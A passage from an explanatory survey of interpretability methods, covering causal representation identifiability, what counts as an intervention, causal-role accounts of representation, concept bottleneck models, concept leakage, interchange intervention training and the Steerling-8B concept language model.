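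Joshi and colleagues are also stricter about counterfactuals than they need to be for a network's own units. In one of their examples, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and they ask what it would have written if the activations in layer 5 had been those from "The Colosseum is in". They say that replacing the activations isn't enough to answer this, because a counterfactual also requires working out the hidden factors behind the original run and holding them fixed. But in a deterministic network, the only such factors are the input and the weights, and we know both, so we can rerun the prompt with the replacement and see the output. It is harder to work out what the model would have written if it had "taken the Eiffel Tower to be in Rome", because we don't know which change to the activations corresponds to this.

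Joshi and colleagues' warning about rival explanations applies to $n$. In "The parents", the subject is also the noun nearest to the verb. If the researcher tests only sentences like this, $n$ could just as well mean "the nearest noun is plural". Joshi and colleagues give the example of a feature labelled "honesty" that might equally deserve the label "formality", if the honest texts in the test set were also more formal. They conclude that a label belongs to a feature together with the set of contrasts used to test it. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet.

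The field of causal representation learning studies when data are varied enough to separate such possibilities. It usually assumes that some variables $c$, which a person could imagine changing, produce the observed data through an unknown function, $x = g(c)$. The aim is to learn a representation

$$h = PDc,$$

where $D$ rescales each variable and $P$ changes their order. If the assumptions guarantee this result, the variables are identifiable up to order and scale.

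An accurate reconstruction of the data isn't enough. Suppose an encoder $r$ turns the data into learned variables and a decoder $q$ turns them back. For any invertible function $m$,

$$q(r(x)) = (q \circ m)\big(m^{-1}(r(x))\big).$$

Two encoder-decoder pairs can reconstruct the same data equally well but use different variables. For example, one pair might have a variable for speech and another for music, while the other pair has their sum and difference. A sparsity penalty, as in a sparse autoencoder (SAE), favours some choices of variables over others, but Joshi and colleagues point out that a low loss doesn't guarantee that the features match separate concepts.

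Sparse shift autoencoders use pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. If the differences are varied enough, the method provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together, it can't separate them.

The same thing happens with grammatical number. Suppose the number of the subject affects the activations along a direction $v_S$, and the number of the nearest noun affects them along $v_N$. The difference between the activations on two sentences is then

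$$\Delta h = \Delta_S v_S + \Delta_N v_N,$$

where $\Delta_S$ and $\Delta_N$ are the changes in the two properties. Going from "The parent" to "The parents" changes both equally, so the activations move along $v_S + v_N$. A million pairs like this would give only that one direction. Going from "The key to the cabinet" to "The keys to the cabinet" changes only the subject, and going to "The key to the cabinets" changes only the nearest noun. A few pairs of each kind would separate the directions.

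Some uses of a variable require less precision. According to Joshi and colleagues, editing a single piece of knowledge requires identifying individual variables, whereas steering a model may only require identifying the right group of them, like the blocks of features that Zaghw and colleagues studied. But they don't think success in practice makes identification unnecessary. Model edits have failed when someone rephrased the question, and probes have failed on unfamiliar data. With an identifiability theorem, researchers at least know which assumption to check after such a failure.

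Recovering a variable up to order and scale doesn't establish which variable is grammatical number, or whether positive values mean singular or plural, so a person has to look at the sentences to name it. Someone also had to think of the example "The key to the cabinets". Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that even a uniquely recovered variable may play no part in the model's computation. On their approach, the evidence for $n$ would therefore consist of data in which the subject's number varies separately from its likely substitutes, followed by interventions on $n$ that change the verb in new kinds of sentence.

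### Which actions count as setting a variable

Jørgensen and colleagues find a problem in the interventions themselves and introduce it with an invented conversation. Omar has measured two quantities, $A$ and $B$, and doesn't know which causes the other. Sofia says that $A$ causes $B$, so if Omar sets $B$ to 5, $A$ will keep its usual distribution. Omar does something that makes $B$ exactly 5, but $A$ becomes exactly 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on $A$ as well. He tries something else, and when $B$ is 5 and $A$ keeps its usual distribution, Sofia says this proves her right.

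Her prediction that $A$ would stay the same couldn't have failed, because she counted an action as an intervention on $B$ only if $A$ stayed the same. The test would have had the same result even if $B$ caused $A$.

Let $P_a$ be the distribution of the variables after an action $a$ in the world, and let $P_{M,d}$ be the distribution that the causal model $M$ predicts for an intervention $d$. The model is valid if, for every action and intervention,

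$$a \text{ counts as } d \;\Longrightarrow\; P_a = P_{M,d}.$$

Under Sofia's rule, $a$ counts as $d$ exactly when $P_a = P_{M,d}$. This makes the condition true by definition, so every causal model that fits the ordinary observations is valid and no experiment can refute it.

The rule is harder to avoid than it looks, because it follows from four requirements that each seem reasonable:

- An action that has exactly the predicted effects of an intervention counts as that intervention.
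- One action doesn't count as two interventions with different predicted effects.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the researcher is modelling.
- An action that creates dependencies the causal graph rules out doesn't count as an intervention.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that any rule meeting all four conditions agrees with Sofia's about every action that changes the distribution, so we have to give up at least one condition to make a causal model testable.

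Under one alternative, any action that gives $B$ the intended value counts as setting $B$, even if it also changes $A$, provided that it creates no dependencies the graph rules out. By this rule, Omar's first attempt counts as setting $B$ to 5 and refutes Sofia's model, even if $A$ does cause $B$. Another rule allows only interventions that make a variable independent of its usual causes. Both rules make a model testable, but they can also make sensible models fail when people can do many different things to the system.

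A more forgiving rule counts only the simplest action that sets the variable. Suppose a study pays people to smoke a pack of cigarettes over a week, and some of them start exercising to protect their health. The results would no longer show the effect of smoking alone. The researchers can't hold everything else fixed, since smokers have to carry lighters and take breaks. But smoking without the new exercise routine is a simpler change than smoking with it, so it's the better test.

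This rule requires a measure of simplicity that doesn't come from the causal model being tested. Jørgensen and colleagues describe a person who can walk to any of six positions, three on the left and three on the right. On the left, the nearest position gives a penalty and the other two give a reward. A model predicts that going left brings a reward two times out of three. This prediction is correct if the simplest way to go left is to pick a position on the left at random, but wrong if it's to take the fewest steps, because the person then always gets the penalty.

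Experienced scientists often share unwritten conventions about what counts as a proper experiment. Jørgensen and colleagues worry that these conventions will be less reliable when a language model proposes the experiments and a human carries them out.

They regard causal models of neural networks as an exception, because it is clear what setting a neuron means and we already know that the network's own graph is correct. But this applies to $n$ only as a number. "Make the subject plural" could correspond to many different changes in the activations, just as "go left" could mean three different positions. A researcher who tries several changes and keeps those that produce a plural verb follows Sofia's rule. An unrestricted alignment map does much the same, since it can be fitted to whichever activations lead to the answer the algorithm predicts.

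To avoid this, the researcher could say in advance that making the subject plural means giving $n$ the value it has on another sentence with a plural subject, while every other unit in that layer keeps its value. If this works with values from "The parents" but not from "The children", the second result counts against her interpretation, and she can't dismiss it as a failed attempt to make the subject plural.

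A successful test still wouldn't fully determine the variable's name, because the same results would also support "the next verb should be plural", which means something different. A valid causal model can also be useless. Jørgensen and colleagues note that even a single variable that always equals 0 has a valid causal model.

### Meaning from causal role

A variable's meaning may depend on everything that affects it and everything it affects. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) developed the three conditions for representation that Millière and Buckner use: in a given task, a pattern must carry information about a property, the system must use that information, and misrepresentation must be possible.

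Geiger, Harding and Icard apply these conditions to $B_2$, a hidden variable in their circuit for comparing pairs of objects. When the circuit runs normally, $B_2$ is 1 if two faces have the same expression and 0 otherwise, so it carries information about whether the expressions match. The circuit uses this information to compute its answer. $B_2$ can also misrepresent the faces. If both are smiling and someone sets $B_2$ to 0, the circuit gives the wrong answer because $B_2$ has the wrong value.

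This account assumes that the inputs and outputs already have meanings. If nobody had said the inputs stood for faces, the role of $B_2$ would only be to compare two numbers. In a language model, the input and output words have the meanings people give them. Geiger, Harding and Icard leave open whether causal role is all there is to meaning.

Comparing $n$ with labelled sentences would test the information condition, and intervening on $n$ would test whether the model uses the information. Measuring a wider range of effects could also distinguish "the subject is plural" from "the next verb should be plural". If $n$ stands for the subject's number, changing it might also make the model write "themselves" instead of "herself" later in the sentence, whereas the pronoun should stay the same if $n$ stands only for the form of the next verb.

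Misrepresentation is harder to establish. Suppose $n$ is +1 after "The key to the cabinets", and the model wrongly continues with "are". Without changing our account of what the network does, we could say either that $n$ means "the subject is plural" and has the wrong value, or that it means "the nearest noun is plural" and has the right value, but the model relies on the wrong noun.

Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss the general form of this problem. Suppose a network follows an algorithm except on a few inputs. Another algorithm that includes the exceptions would match the network better, and under that description the network never misrepresents anything. To call the exceptions mistakes, we need a reason to prefer the first algorithm even though it is less accurate. The first algorithm may be simpler and lead to better predictions overall, or the larger system may treat the exceptions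 as errors and tend to correct them.

Training provides some correction of this kind. Most writers put "is" after "The key to the cabinets", so a model that predicts "are" does worse on such sentences. The philosopher Nicholas Shea connects representation with processes like learning and natural selection. On his account, representations are internal states that have exploitable relations to the world and take part in processes that serve some task. If training kept $n$ because it helped the model make verbs agree with their subjects, that is a reason to say that $n$ represents the subject's number, sometimes wrongly. The reason is weaker if the subject was the noun nearest the verb in almost all the training sentences, because $n$ would then have been nearly as useful if it recorded the nearest noun's number.

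*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts a condition on information almost identical to Harding's, but does not require the possibility of misrepresentation. Harding wants representation to explain why a system succeeds and misrepresentation to explain why it fails, but the paper argues that neither explains anything alone. This is plausible, since a later layer could produce the wrong verb even when $n$ has the right value.

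The paper also objects that Harding's conditions depend on the task. Under them, $n$ could represent the subject's number when the model completes a sentence but not when it translates one. This is awkward for a general theory of representation, as the paper says, but it suits experiments, which test only particular tasks.

### Units that divide the answers

Four invented units show where these approaches lead to different conclusions. The working unit is +1 when the subject is plural and −1 when it's singular, and the verb's form depends on the unit's value. The idle unit has the same values as the working unit, but nothing later in the network uses them. The dormant unit is 0 on every sentence, but setting it to +1 makes the verb plural. The nearest-noun unit is +1 when the noun nearest the verb is plural and −1 when it's singular, and the verb's form depends on the unit's value.

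| Unit | Matches labels for plural subjects | Matches the variable for the subject's number recovered from varied data | Setting it to +1 gives a plural verb | Meets Harding's conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Idle | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Dormant | No | No | Yes | No |
| Nearest-noun | On short sentences | No, it matches the one for the nearest noun's number | Yes | Disputed |

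Labels and identifiability can't distinguish the working unit from the idle one, so we also need interventions. Interventions can mislead too. Setting the dormant unit to +1 has the expected effect, but copying its value from a sentence with a plural subject does nothing, because the value is always 0. Copying also shows that the nearest-noun unit doesn't track the subject if the value comes from "The keys to the cabinet", where the subject is plural but the unit's value is −1. This is a good reason to specify in advance that the test will copy naturally occurring values from sentences in which the subject and nearest noun differ in number.

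These tests establish how the nearest-noun unit behaves, but not whether to call it a faulty record of the subject's number or an accurate record of the nearest noun's. The first description explains why the unit is useful and why "The key to the cabinets are" is a mistake. The second is better for predicting the model's behavior, because it specifies when the model will make that mistake.

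## Networks trained to contain variables with chosen meanings

Researchers can choose variables and their meanings first, then train a network so that those variables help determine its output. This is one way to avoid disputes about what a unit found in a trained network represents. For example, researchers may never settle whether a unit records the grammatical number of the subject or of the nearest noun. Weight-sparse training also makes a network easier to interpret, but researchers must still work out what its parts represent afterwards. When the meanings are chosen in advance, researchers instead need to check that the trained variables have those meanings.

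### Concept bottlenecks

Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, write such a model as

$$x \xrightarrow{\;\phi\;} c \xrightarrow{\;\psi\;} y.$$

The network $\phi$ turns the input $x$ into a list $c$ of values for named concepts, and $\psi$ computes the prediction $y$ from those values alone. In the original version, $\psi$ is linear, so the prediction is a weighted sum of the concept values. For a photograph of an animal, the concepts might be "striped" and "large", and the prediction might be whether the animal is a tiger.

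Each training photograph needs labels for the concepts as well as for the answer. The loss therefore has two terms, one for errors in the answer and one for errors in the concepts:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{concept}}$$

To intervene, a user replaces a concept value and lets $\psi$ recompute the prediction. If the network misses the stripes in a dim photograph, the user can set "striped" to 1 and see whether the prediction changes. The meanings of 0 and 1 were stated before training, so the variable is meant to have a concrete interpretation. But $\phi$ is an ordinary network whose neurons have no stated meanings, so the model as a whole isn't compositionally interpretable in Tull and colleagues' sense.

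A fixed list of concepts rarely contains everything a task requires. To recover accuracy, concept embedding models represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number. This vector is a mix of one vector for "present" and another for "absent", weighted by the concept's predicted probability. A user who sets the concept to "present" selects the first vector. Both vectors depend on the input, so they can carry details that the label leaves out.

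Causal concept embedding models also have arrows between concepts. In an ordinary bottleneck, correcting one concept doesn't change the others. In a causal model of lung disease with the concepts "smokes" and "tar in the lungs", the mechanism for "tar" could take "smokes" as an input, along with other information from the patient's records. Setting "smokes" to "no" would then lower "tar" and, through it, the predicted risk, but setting "tar" directly wouldn't affect "smokes". Whether these predictions hold for a real patient depends on whether the model's arrows and mechanisms match the real causal relationships.

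### When a variable carries more than its name

A variable trained on concept labels may carry more information than its label describes. Suppose a network must recognise tigers using the single concept "striped", and the four animals below are equally common.

| Animal | Striped? | Value of the "striped" variable | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | Yes | 1.0 | Tiger |
| Striped cat | Yes | 0.8 | Not a tiger |
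| Lion | No | 0 | Not a tiger |
| Black cat | No | 0 | Not a tiger |

If the variable recorded only stripes, the network couldn't distinguish a tiger from a striped cat. At best, it would give both a 50% chance of being a tiger, for an average task loss of 2 × 0.693 / 4 = 0.35. The network in the table sets the variable to 0.8 for the cat, and its output layer predicts "tiger" only when the variable is above 0.9. With a steep enough threshold, the task loss is almost zero. The concept loss is −ln(0.8) / 4 = 0.06, so with $\lambda = 1$ training favours this solution.

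A larger $\lambda$ would not reliably prevent this. It would have to exceed about 6 to outweigh the benefit of writing 0.8, but the network could write 0.98 instead, and then $\lambda$ would have to be nearly 70.

This is concept leakage, in which a variable carries information beyond its name, here the animal's size. The variable's values are correct for all four animals when rounded to 0 or 1. But suppose a user sees that the striped cat is striped and sets the variable to 1. The output changes to "tiger", which is wrong even though the user's value for the concept is correct.

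Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) argue in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* that accuracy on concept labels is not enough for interpretability, which they treat as a machine's ability to communicate with a particular person. The word "intraepithelial", for example, may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but meaningless to the patient. Labels from an existing dataset can also use a familiar word differently than the user does.

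Their framework starts with the factors in the world that produce an input, such as an animal's stripes and size. A variable in the machine is disentangled if, when one of these factors is held fixed, changing the others does not affect it. In the example, suppose stripes and size vary independently, with each value equally common. Among striped animals the variable averages 0.9, but it is 1.0 if we also set the size to large and 0.8 if we set it to small. This difference of 0.1 from the average would be zero if the variable recorded only stripes. Marconato and colleagues show that leakage in general is a failure of disentanglement.

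But disentanglement isn't sufficient for interpretability. A variable that depended only on an animal's weight, but was 3 at 10 kg, 1 at 20 kg and 2 at 30 kg, would be disentangled but very hard to interpret. Marconato and colleagues therefore require alignment, a stronger correspondence between the machine's variables and the concepts a person already uses. They also extend alignment to concepts that are independent only in groups, and to concepts that influence one another.

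Rounding the variable to 0 or 1 would stop the leak in the example, but a network with many concepts could encode size in irrelevant ones. To prevent the leak, Koh and colleagues trained the two parts separately, giving the output part the true labels. Writing 0.8 then has no benefit, but the network can no longer recognise tigers reliably. Another remedy is to add unnamed variables for whatever the named ones leave out, and to penalise overlap between the two sets. The added variables can then encode size, but the output depends partly on variables without names.

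### Interchange intervention training

Concept labels specify what a variable should record, but not what should happen when someone changes it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, train on the changes themselves. Their method, interchange intervention training (IIT), uses the swaps that causal abstraction uses as a test:

1. The analyst writes a high-level causal model and assigns a fixed group of neurons to each of its variables.
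2. She picks a base, a source and a variable, and makes matching interchange interventions on the high-level model and the network.
3. The loss measures how far the network's output is from the high-level model's, and gradient descent adjusts the network's weights. Weights before the swap receive corrections from both the base run and the source run.

Interchange intervention training (IIT) fixes the alignment between the causal model and the network, then trains the network to fit it, so the right answers have to come from changes in the network and not from a flexible map. Distributed alignment search, which the same group developed the following year, keeps the network fixed and trains the alignment.

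Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that computes AND:

$$h_1 = 0.45a + 0.05b, \quad h_2 = 0.05a + 0.5b, \quad y = h_1 + h_2 - 1$$

The network outputs "true" when $y$ is positive, which is correct on all four inputs. In the high-level model, one variable stores $a$ and the other stores $b$. With (0,1) as the base and (1,0) as the source, swapping the first variable should give "true", because both stored values are then 1. But the network returns 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05, which means "false". It fails 6 of the 32 possible swaps, so its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 81.25%. After a single update on this swap, the same calculation gives about 0.13, and the network gives the correct output for all 32 swaps.

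If the loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network. This is because no term of the loss can be negative, so each must be zero, and a zero term means that the two outputs agree on that swap. The guarantee covers swaps of one variable at a time.

Training never makes a loss such as cross-entropy exactly zero, but a network can pass every swap with some loss remaining, as the AND network does. A small average loss also limits how many swaps can fail. When the network doesn't rank the right answer first, that answer's probability is at most ½, so the loss on that swap is at least 0.69. If the average loss is 0.01, at most 1.4% of the swaps can fail. This limit applies only to the pairs included in the average.

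One of Geiger and colleagues' experiments shows that training a network to contain variables with chosen meanings can mean little for new inputs. Each input was a grid of four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determined which of the other three was the answer. Certain digits never appeared in certain positions during training, but they did in the test.

| Training method | Correct answers on the test | IIA in training | IIA on the test |
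|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 88.8% | 20.6% |
| With labels for each digit | 0% | 89.4% | 20.5% |
| IIT | 93.9% | 99.0% | 94.9% |
| IIT without swaps between positions | 0.1% | 99.5% | 16.9% |

The full method also swapped digits between positions, for example moving the network's representation of a bottom-left digit to the top right. Without those swaps, the network matched the high-level model almost perfectly in training but hardly at all on the test. Digit labels alone didn't help, but combining them with IIT raised the test score to 96.0%.

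On a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, IIT brought BERT's accuracy and IIA close to 100% when the chosen variable was in layer 6 or later. Training on extra sentences also gave perfect answers but a very low IIA, so the network was solving the task in some other way. IIT was less successful with a network that turned commands into movements on a grid. Even when IIT was combined with labels, the network produced the right sequence for only 25.8% of commands that required a longer sequence than any in training. These networks were small by current standards, and the researchers could write down a complete solution to each task, which nobody can do for general language use.

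IIT can also penalise leakage. A tiger and a striped cat are both striped, so swapping the value of "striped" between them shouldn't change either answer. In the leaky network, the swap changes the answer for the cat to "tiger". IIT wouldn't penalise extra information that never affects the output, but that information would also do less harm.

### A language model with named concepts

Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, scaled the bottleneck up to a language model, Steerling-8B, with 8 billion parameters and 1.35 trillion tokens of training text. They call a model inherently interpretable, for a given set of variables and interventions, if it meets five conditions:

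- **Nativeness:** the variables are part of the computation that produces the output.
- **Agreement:** the explanation predicts the effect of an intervention, to within a stated error, before anyone carries it out.
- **Validity:** training prepared the model for interventions of this kind.
- **Interpretation:** each variable has a description that people can understand and that accurately says what it encodes.
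- **Coverage:** the variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

The definition doesn't require every neuron or attention head to have a meaning, and in Steerling-8B they don't. The concepts come after the last of 32 ordinary transformer layers, where the model splits its hidden state $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

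Here $k_i$ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly named concept $i$ is present, and $K_i$ is a vector that the model learns for that concept. There are 33,732 named concepts. The $u_j$ and $U_j$ are the corresponding numbers and vectors for 101,196 unnamed concepts, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The output layer is linear, so changing $k_i$ by $\Delta$ changes the score of a word $y$ by exactly $\Delta\,(K_i \cdot W_y)$, where $W_y$ contains the layer's weights for $y$.

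This prediction depends on holding $\varepsilon$ fixed. The model computes $\varepsilon$ by subtracting the other two parts from $h$, so recomputing it after the edit would restore the original $h$ and undo the edit. As with any feature derived from neurons, the intervention is well defined only when we specify which other variables stay fixed.

A forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, objects that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. With $\varepsilon$ fixed, the named concepts affect the output by construction. But the 32 layers before them may already have computed the answer, in which case the concepts describe the answer more than they explain how the model computed it.

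### How much the named concepts cover

In the finished base model, the concepts account for 87.6% of the prediction, measured by the size of each part's contribution to the word scores. This figure includes the unnamed concepts, so it gives no useful lower limit on the share that comes from concepts with chosen meanings. For example, if the named concepts contributed 0.5 to a word's score, the unnamed ones 6.5 and the remainder 1, the concepts would together account for 87.5% of the prediction, but the named ones for only about 6%.

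The unnamed concepts are more like the features of a sparse autoencoder, because someone has to work out what they mean after training. Guide Labs does this in *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* by looking at the words that each concept's vector promotes most.

The remainder could in principle be left out. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing it from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But when Madsen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without it, coverage became 100% by definition and accuracy fell from about 36% to 31% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to passages. They therefore kept the remainder in their design.

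### Whether the labels hold

A trillion words are too many to label by hand, so Madsen and colleagues had a language model write about 500 million short tags for 44 million passages. They grouped the tags into concepts, which a language model then named, and a smaller model applied the concepts to the whole training corpus. Because a language model chose most of the meanings, Marconato and colleagues' concern about labels that a particular user doesn't share applies here.

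To check the names, Madsen and colleagues showed people the words most characteristic of passages with a given label. In 55% of responses, people judged that the words formed a recognisable concept, and in 17% they judged them incoherent. For 34 concepts, the researchers also collected ratings, from 1 to 5, of different possible names for the same words. The automatic names averaged 3.98, names written by people 3.50, and names taken from similar concepts 2.72. So the names describe the labelled passages well, at least where those passages have something in common, but these ratings don't test the variables in Steerling-8B.

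A language model rated how well the names of those concepts matched the words their vectors promote, and gave an average of 3.77 out of 5. Guide Labs also reports that the model detects named concepts in new text with a score of 96.2%, where guessing would get 50%. The concept loss of 0.002 is less informative, because a loss that small is easy to reach when nearly every concept is absent from any given passage. If a passage has eight labels, giving all 33,732 concepts the same small probability would also produce a loss of about 0.002.

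None of these figures would reveal a leak, where a variable's precise value carries information that its name doesn't mention. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" variable that also encodes gender. It could be active on the right passages and promote the right words, and the predicted effect of changing it would still be exact, but interpreting it as only "sports" would be wrong.

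Their main remedy is a gradual version of Koh and colleagues' separate training. Early in training, the output layer receives the true labels instead of the model's own concept values, and the share of true labels then falls. In a test on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the match between names and promoted words scored about 3.7 when that share stayed at half or more and about 2.6 when it fell to zero, with no difference in the model's other abilities. For Steerling-8B, they lowered the share to half by the midpoint of the main training run and kept it there for the rest of the run. They reduced it to zero only in the last stage, because no true labels exist when people use the model. The names still matched the promoted words afterward, but training in the last stage again favored leakage.

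Madsen and colleagues also penalise statistical dependence between the named and unnamed parts. Their measure of this dependence fell from 1.91 to 1.55 in the last stage of training, then rose to 2.86 when they trained the model to follow instructions. Even a value of zero wouldn't rule out leakage, since the named concept "sports" could encode gender even if the unnamed concepts didn't.

### Steering and the cost in performance

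People can also steer Steerling-8B towards a concept while it writes, by adding the concept's vector to the hidden state in earlier layers. The exact formula doesn't cover this steering, because later layers process the change. After the main training, about a third of the concepts tested never became active, however strongly the researchers added the concepts' vectors. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to a failure of validity, since the model's training had not included such interventions. They added short phases of training in which they inserted a concept and rewarded the model for responding to it, which resembles IIT.

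Steering improved modestly, from an average score of 1.02 to 1.15 on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines how clearly the text expresses the concept with how well it reads. Putting the concept's name and description in the prompt scored 1.16 with the earlier version of the model.

The base model averages 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks, where six open models of similar size average between 48.2% and 67.3%. After instruction training, it averages 33.6% on a different set of tests, where five comparable models average between 27.9% and 55.4%. The other models were trained on different data with 2 to 16 times as much computation, so the differences in scores don't measure how much the concepts lower performance.

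Madsen and colleagues come closer to measuring the penalty for including the concepts by training smaller models with and without them on the same data. They conclude that the penalty is small and stays constant with scale. Their largest run used about 1/250 of the computation used to train Steerling-8B, so the penalty at Steerling-8B's size is still an extrapolation.
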